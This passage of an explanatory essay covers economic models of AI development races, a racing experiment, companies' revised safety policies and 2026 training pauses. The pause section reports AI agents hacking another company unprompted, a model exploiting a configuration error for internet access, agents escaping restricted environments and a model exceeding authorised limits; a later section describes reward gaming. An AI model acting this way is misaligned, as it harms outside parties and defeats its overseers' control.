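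Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The variable e is the enmity between teams, so a team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If all n teams choose the same safety level, s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, since an AI would have worked with probability s whoever built it, and e is what the team gains by being the builder. But the team's AI is also more likely to fail in the races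 it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with μ, because cutting corners achieves little when ability decides the race.

How much risk teams take also depends on what they know about each other's ability. If each team knows only its own ability, weak teams take larger risks to compensate. If everyone's ability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it takes just enough risk that trying to overtake it isn't worthwhile for the runner-up. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the strongest team sets its safety at only 0.3. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race where ability ranges from 0 to 2, so dropping every precaution helps a team as much as gaining half the full range of ability.

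| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any ability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all abilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. When each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If ability ranges up to 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

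A disaster in this model is equally bad for every team, so no team can shift the harm onto others. Teams risk it because they also dislike losing. When teams know neither their own abilities nor their rivals', those without enmity would all choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. They note that secrecy, which their result about information might seem to favour, can make trust harder to build.

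### The price of a month's delay

A company also chooses how quickly to develop its technology. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the speed that competing companies would choose with the speed they would choose under a common rule that set one pace for all of them. The paper models frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses what share to use for making its AI models more capable. Its customers use the rest.

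Throughout this period there is a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Gan has in mind a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The hazard rate rises with capability and the speed of progress, and safety research lowers it. Slowing down lets a company learn more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but it also keeps the company at each dangerous level for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. If safety researchers learned nothing over time, V would be negative in his baseline, and the companies would not slow down, either on their own or under a common rule.

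A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each company has a business worth B at the end, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Gan's baseline uses these values:

- There are three companies (N = 3).
- Money loses 0.25% of its value for each month that a company has to wait for it (r = 0.25%).
- The prize makes up half of the industry's final value (π = 0.5), so it is worth 3B.
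- The reward for arriving early, κ, is 0.075 a month. A company with a one-year head start has 2.5 times the odds of a rival.

Suppose one company considers waiting another month. It would get its money later, which costs 0.25% of what it expects to receive. It would also be less likely to win. Each month changes its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, and with a prize of this size that is worth another 2.5%. The delay therefore costs it 2.75%. In return a catastrophe becomes less likely, but since the company controls only its own research, it removes just a third of the hazard that would disappear if all three companies waited. It accepts the delay only if a third of V is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%. (Gan rounds this to 8.3%.) In general, a racing company waits only if

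V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule makes all three companies wait together. It removes the whole of V and leaves each company's chance of winning unchanged, so the only cost is the later income. The companies as a group should accept another month whenever

V ≥ r

or 0.25%. A racing company thus demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

Part of the difference arises because a company that slows down also protects its rivals, who pay it nothing for this. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the harm to rivals that a company ignores when making its decision. This externality alone raises the requirement from 0.25% to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

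| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
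| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The companies themselves would gain from the rule. Under Gan's payoff formula, each company's expected payoff is more than three times as large as in the race, because the company is much more likely to survive to receive it.

The takeoff still ends after 69 months when companies spend only 0.06% on capability, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. By then they would have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start, so even a tiny share would be a large amount. Investors might not keep paying for such growth while capabilities barely improved, and if they stopped, the takeoff would take much longer with so small a share going to capability.

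One company can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If it cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The careful company arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. This supports many AI companies' complaint that slowing down alone would sacrifice their position for a modest gain in safety.

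Gan also considers what would happen if every company immediately published all its discoveries about capability. Nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would advance all the others, so each would take the whole hazard into account and choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out misuse of the discoveries, which was Nielsen's main worry about superintelligence. Publication could therefore slow the race while making dangerous knowledge easier to get.

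### How much of the gap comes from the contest

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Gan divides this reduction between the contest and the hazard externality, but the shares depend on which is removed first. If the contest is removed first, by eliminating the reward for arriving early, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the reduction. If each company instead first has to count the whole hazard that its own research adds, it accepts a month's delay if V is at least 2.75% and devotes 3.1% of its computing power to capability, and the risk falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that lowers the risk to 6%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction.

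The two causes multiply each other's effects, as the tool and its careless controllers did in the earlier example. A company that counts only a third of the hazard gives every reason for speed, including the prize, three times the weight it should. Gan reports an average of 65% over the two orders, but the risks themselves are more useful for choosing a policy. Ending the contest alone would leave a 12% chance of catastrophe, and correcting the externality alone would leave 33%.

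The 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says that they are not estimates. He also assumes that racing companies would spend 50% of their computing power on capability, and sets κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the pull of the prize would have to be if companies raced that fast, faced that much danger and understood it, but it can't show that the prize drives real companies.

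If racing carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, a company needs V to be only 1.7%, and the contest explains 69% or 20% of the gap. At a 10% risk, companies would spend at least half their computing power on capability even with no prize for arriving first, because V at that level would be only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that discounting and the hazard externality together require. A common rule would still slow them down, because 0.63% is more than 0.25%.

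Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But managers who believed something similar would race even if nobody could win a prize. This is the problem of mistaken beliefs again: if the true risk were 75%, sharing out the prize would do little to slow companies that thought it was 10%. (Gan also finds that companies would partly offset extra safety spending by going faster, and that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would not slow them, as it sets no limit on speed.)

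### Rivals that watch each other

The companies in Gan's model each choose one speed and keep to it, so none can respond to what the others do. Real companies say that their choices depend on their rivals. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, though Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with these remarks and ask why it is so hard to stop together.

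In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Only progress at the frontier is dangerous, as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of technology. The danger therefore ends once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning from what they have built.

Early on, each firm may gain more from continuing than it loses through the added risk. If the risk grows, the firms reach a point where either would stop if the other did. When each can immediately see what the other is doing, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. Competition may lead firms to develop the technology further than a monopolist would have, but it doesn't make disaster certain.

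This requires firms to notice quickly when a rival stops. Until the rival finds out, a firm that has stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger. If detection is slow enough, both firms may rationally race forever, and disaster becomes certain. In the paper's numerical example, though, detection would have to be extremely slow. Racing forever can be rational only if a firm takes more than fifteen units of time, on average, to discover that its rival has stopped, whereas an endless race would cause a disaster after one unit on average.

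Distrust is a greater obstacle. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low, the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to ruin, depending on what each expects the other to do. If trust is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever is small.

In the same example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much to a firm as an endless race, so trust can count as high, and two firms may stop, even if each sees only an 8% chance that the other is rational. At that level of trust, however, better monitoring can at first make stopping harder. If firms take more than about 2.3 units of time to detect a stop, they can agree to stop simultaneously. If they detect it somewhat faster, each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither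 stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units.

Companies usually have milder options than stopping forever. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety work advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while capabilities stay within what safety work can handle. Above that level, the danger stays constant or grows as the gap widens, and it continues during a pause because the firms still have the dangerous systems.

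One of the paper's examples sets the maximum speed of development at 1 and the speed of safety work at a half. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time. If one firm races while the other keeps its pace, the racing firm's profits grow faster by 1. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the hazard rate of racing:

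| Hazard rate of racing | Lasting outcomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Both firms gain more from racing than they lose through the danger |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to |
| Above 1 | Pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

In the middle range, a firm can earn only slightly more by racing than by holding back. At a hazard rate of 0.9, a leader that slowed down while its rival raced would earn 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth when they keep to the speed of that work.

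High risk rules out endless racing only if the firms' capabilities start near a safe level. If capabilities already far exceed what safety work can handle, a pause would mean a long period of danger without growth, so the leader keeps racing. An agreement to pace development is therefore easier to sustain if firms make it before they have built systems they can't control.

Companies often use new models internally for some time before releasing them. A firm whose rival sees only released models can break an agreement in secret and build a lead before the rival can react. In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the delay before rivals learn of a new model is short enough. Whatever the delay, pacing fails at low risk and can survive at high risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by working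 inside the companies and reporting on models before their release.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information usually made a race more dangerous. Their teams chose their precautions once and couldn't react to each other, so a team that learned a rival's strength learned only how much risk it needed to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, by contrast, learn about each other's conduct and can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. The possibility of such responses also makes Gan's conclusion that companies would break a voluntary agreement on speed less secure than it looks. He acknowledges that his results could change if companies adjusted their speed over time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threat of renewed racing can keep two firms to a slow pace without a government to enforce it.

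### Whether a larger catastrophe would deter racing

High risk helps to stop the race in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a catastrophe everyone would share does not deter anyone, however large it is.

Tan considers two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to perform every human cognitive task. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and the country gains its whole value, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. In the winner-takes-all case, their expected payoffs are:

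Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The loss from the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country deploys as soon as πV exceeds I.

Suppose deployment costs $100bn, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country $10 trillion. A country afraid of coming second deploys once AGI is worth $200bn. If it compared deployment with a world in which nobody deployed, it would wait until AGI was worth $10.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because countries deploy there even though they expect to be worse off than if nobody did. A worse catastrophe only widens this range. If it would cost $20 trillion, the top rises to $20.2 trillion and the bottom stays at $200bn.

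Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't launch one either, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In his model of the AI race, waiting provides no such safety, because the rival deploys anyway and its system is just as likely to fail.

This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless. If there is any chance that the rival would also hold back, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose that chance is 10%. A country that deploys then creates a danger that might otherwise not have existed, at an expected cost to itself of 10% of 50% of $10 trillion, or $500bn. It now deploys only if AGI is worth at least $1.2 trillion, six times the previous threshold. With a $20 trillion catastrophe, the threshold rises to $2.2 trillion.

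Tan defends his assumption by saying he describes a race already under way. He contrasts his paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide beforehand whether to race and can cooperate if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. But a race that has begun can still slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms are trying to judge whether a rival would slow down too. When trust is low enough, those firms also race to disaster, and Tan in effect assumes there is no trust.

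| Model | Can players respond to each other? | What happens to the danger if one player holds back? | Does greater danger encourage restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | No, each chooses one speed | It falls, because each company adds its own part of the hazard | Yes, but too little |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, by stopping for good | It ends only if the rival stops too | Yes, given enough trust |
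| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, by changing speed | It falls while a leader waits for its rival to catch up | Yes |
| Tan | No, the rival deploys anyway | It stays the same | No |

Tan's pessimism is better founded when each country thinks it is the safer developer. Suppose a country puts its own chance of building a safe system at 50% and its rival's at 45%. By deploying first, it expects to avoid $500bn of catastrophic losses at a cost of $100bn, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. In this case, a larger potential catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry. Both countries can believe they are the safer developer, although at least one must be wrong. According to Tan, several heads of AI companies have justified their work in similar terms.

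One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. In the $10 trillion example, the follower would have to receive 49.5% of AGI's value for the leader to wait as long as is best for the two countries together. The companies in Gan's model respond to much less sharing. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and κ stayed the same, they would cut the share of their computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. They respond more readily because each company can lower the danger by slowing down, which the countries in Tan's model can't do.

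None of these models gives separate weight to people outside the race. Gan's common rule maximises what the companies receive, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profits. When the risk is low, both of those firms prefer racing to pacing development, so a binding agreement would not help them. The rest of the population might still want them to slow down, because they would share the disaster but receive few of the profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace development if they counted any of society's losses as their own.

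## How people and AI companies behave under competition

Models of a race show what rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid strangers to race each other online to see how people actually behave. The safety promises that AI companies have revised and the training they paused during 2026 are evidence of how the companies behave.

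### A race between strangers

Each participant in the experiment represented a company competing with one other person's company. In every round, the two players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

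Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's appetite for risk to predict Unsafe moves, and measured it by having each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The data supported neither hypothesis. In the main analysis of 338 people, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, and the choice of gamble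 did not predict Unsafe moves. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The payoffs may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
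|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

When the maximum is 60% or 90%, two players who always play Unsafe do far worse than two who always play Safe. But a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a Safe rival, and raising the maximum from 60% to 90% barely reduces the value of that move. At 10% there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always play Unsafe do slightly better than two who always play Safe.

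After finding no support for their hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In their fullest model, for a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move was Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would then have a chance of about 65%.

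Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only in some situations. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296, enough to lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 43%. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the model leaves out each player's opening move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients add up to a small positive number, so being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play, if anything. Being ahead has no significant effect in a simpler model that averages over these situations. One likely reason is that players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rivals, so less careful players tended to lead. The paper's title claims more than these results can support.

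The copying may also be weaker than it looks. If two people who both like Unsafe are paired, their Unsafe moves will follow each other even if neither is reacting to the other. The researchers' preregistered statistical model allows for this by giving each pair its own baseline. In that model, the coefficient for the rival's last move is only 0.282, just short of significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their coefficients as the effect of one move on the next.

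Nobody outside the race could get hurt in this game, and only winners bore the consequences of the risks they had taken, so there was no moral hazard. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This doesn't establish that competition by itself makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival and there were no solitary developers for comparison. Unsafe moves also earned more in each round.

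Unlike these players, companies have boards, reputations and several rivals, can talk to each other, and have much more than £2 at stake. The game is therefore more useful as a source of predictions. If companies behave like its players, they will respond more to what their rivals do than to the size of the danger, and will relax their precautions when a rival does.

### Promises that depend on rivals

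Most of what AI companies do about extreme risks is voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks set out how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and because each company writes its own, it can include exceptions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning appears to be that a safeguard on one model prevents less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere.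 If every company kept to these conditions and could measure its rivals' safeguards accurately, standards might still fall a long way, but no lower than those of the least careful developer.

In the same month, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine a new model, when they used to have months. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true. Shorter tests do no harm if they find as much as longer ones, but the public had no way to check whether they did.

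Fudenberg and Koh recall that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a pause if every competitor joined it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time committed the company to pause development, even alone, if its safeguards were not adequate for its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world would be less safe.

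Both companies made their caution depend on their rivals, as the incentive argument predicts. Their stated reasons are weaker evidence about their motives, because a company that just wanted to move faster could also blame its competitors. And if Anthropic was right that stopping while others continued would make the world less safe, a developer that counted everyone's losses as its own might have made the same change. But a company with much to gain from continuing is a poor judge of whether stopping would help.

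### The pauses of 2026

Competitive incentives do not always stop AI companies from slowing down. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

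Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks after OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time pausing the training and internal use of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them do so. OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, ending a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security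 concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. But by late November, OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2 (thezvi, in *AI #196*).

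On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. In his explanation, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it could yet meet, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

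| Company | What it held back in 2026 | What came before | Length or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, summer | Two incidents with its own models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days |
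| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in internal safety tests | One launch; a later version was out by late November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

### Why they stopped and what it cost

Three of the five decisions followed incidents in which a company's models had done something nobody wanted. By mid-August the companies also faced bad publicity and the prospect of new rules. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their general release and a proposal by Hassabis for a body that would test models across the industry. Because these pressures arrived together, nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed to the decisions.

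The incidents gave the companies a strong self-interest in stopping, because a break-in at a named company is easy to trace, and customers, courts and legislators can all respond to it. Self-interest doesn't guarantee restraint, since Boeing kept the 737 MAX flying after the first crash despite its strong interest in preventing a second. But the pauses fit the narrower claim that controllers take account of harm that people can trace to them. They are weaker evidence of how a company would treat a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

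Siegler compares that August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers have to slow down and may not overtake. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since the companies had no formal agreement. It is also unclear whether either company slowed down because the other had. Both had suffered incidents in July, so each might have paused for its own reasons. The experiment has the same difficulty, since two similar players can appear to copy each other.

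The pauses were short by the standards of the race. Amodei still called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In Gan's model, each month of delay lowers a company's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points. At that rate, six weeks would lower it by about 2.5 points and eleven days by about 0.6, though these figures only illustrate the scale. A company might accept such losses for safety but refuse to wait a year.

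Anthropic's November delay is the hardest of these decisions to explain by fear of punishment. No rival had agreed to match it, and Amodei says it followed no new incident. It also seems to go further than the February policy required, since a company only a few months ahead of its rivals doesn't obviously have a significant lead.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that during the pause Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Amodei said the company would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its security by January. Smaller research projects continued, however, and he acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time.

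Anthropic could also afford to wait, because its stock market flotation on 19 November had raised a record $81.3bn. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that the shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement. A broker recommended the shares and an index provider added them to its index that same day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but the delay clearly didn't make the price fall. The article also warns that a pause lasting beyond January could affect the business in the second half of 2027.

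None of these pauses gave rivals much of a signal. Anthropic disclosed its November delay only after the delay had begun, and OpenAI didn't tell the public until three weeks after it had resumed training. An unannounced pause may make one company's AI systems safer, but rivals can't respond to restraint they haven't seen, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

### Calls for a common pace

People inside the companies have asked for a more lasting measure than separate pauses. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier AI. The AI Daily Brief (2026) lists press reports that more than 1,100 AI workers had signed it, including leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies endorsed it. Fudenberg and Koh later put the number of signatories at over 1,300.

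The letter is good evidence that many employees would prefer a slower race, but weaker evidence that their employers would accept one, because the companies gave up little by endorsing a request for government help. In the experiment's terms, the signatories were asking for rules under which a Safe player would not have to lose.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed, and Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers, after years of feuding, had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, was more cautious about calling it a turning point because other forces were still pushing for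 speed.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. His example supports the view that a company can hold back without an agreement, but a company can delay a launch while continuing to build more capable models.

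Slowing down might also suit the leading companies for reasons unrelated to safety. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether they were pausing for safety or retreating for strategic reasons. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each advance in capability costs far more than the last, so investors can more easily see a path to profit if companies stop spending billions on an endless race. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Each position matches the financial interests of the speaker or his industry, which is a reason to examine the arguments closely but does not make any of them wrong.

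If AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. According to UA.News, OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. The law that protects customers from collusion may therefore make it harder for companies to escape a race that most of them say they dislike.

Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that Amodei discussed legislation in the second part of his essay. He proposed that for roughly 60 to 90 days after building a much more capable model, a company should not be allowed to use it to improve the next one. He compared this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. He also favoured barring companies from training or deploying models above a given level of capability until they had safeguards to match.

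Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. They wanted a limit on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. Before moving up to the next level, a company would have to show that it could protect against the dangers of that level. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. That would seriously weaken any agreement that depends on rivals checking each other's speed.

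The two proposals differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants a government body with the power to block dangerous models, because he thinks only a law can make every company comply. OpenAI did not specify what role the government should have, or what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

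## AI systems that act without being told to

MCAS could push the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down without a command from the pilot, but it followed a fixed rule that engineers had written. By contrast, a person gives an AI agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps and carries them out, for example by writing and running programs. The person decides whether to run it and what it can access, but does not choose its individual actions and often could not predict them. Such a system is therefore hard to class as either a tool or a controller. In economic terms, its developer is a principal who can neither fully instruct nor fully observe the agent.

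### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) build on this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's actions, and the system comes to favour actions that score well. The rule that sets the scores, called the reward function, works like the pay clause in an employment contract. A complete contract would fix the pay for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, some behaviour is too hard to verify, and drafting takes effort. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

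Employment contracts are incomplete too, yet most employees behave sensibly. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts, reputation and conscience fill the gap in the contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase, so it knocks it over.

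An employee has interests of her own, which her employer has to work around. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their goals match, and they conflict only where the reward function differs from what the designer wanted. But the designer can't correct that conflict with a fine or the threat of dismissal, which work on people because people already care about money and their careers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could write all human norms into a machine, and think it would have to learn to consult them, as an employee does.

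The comparison also fails, this time in the developer's favour, because an AI developer can observe more than Holmstrom's owner, who could not see how hard the repairman worked. The developer can record nearly everything an agent does, along with much of the text in which it reasons before acting. But thousands of agents produce far more text than people can read, so how much the developer sees depends largely on how much it spends on monitoring.

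Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom later studied jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. They found that a large reward for the measurable part draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may teach only what the test covers, so a fixed salary may be better. An AI developer who rewards a system heavily for passing tests runs a similar risk.

### Dangerous whoever builds it

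Nielsen's worry was about superintelligence that does what its developers want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would not do what they want. In outline, their argument is:

1. Developers do not write a system's aims into it. They train it until it behaves well on examples they can check, and many different aims would produce the same behaviour.
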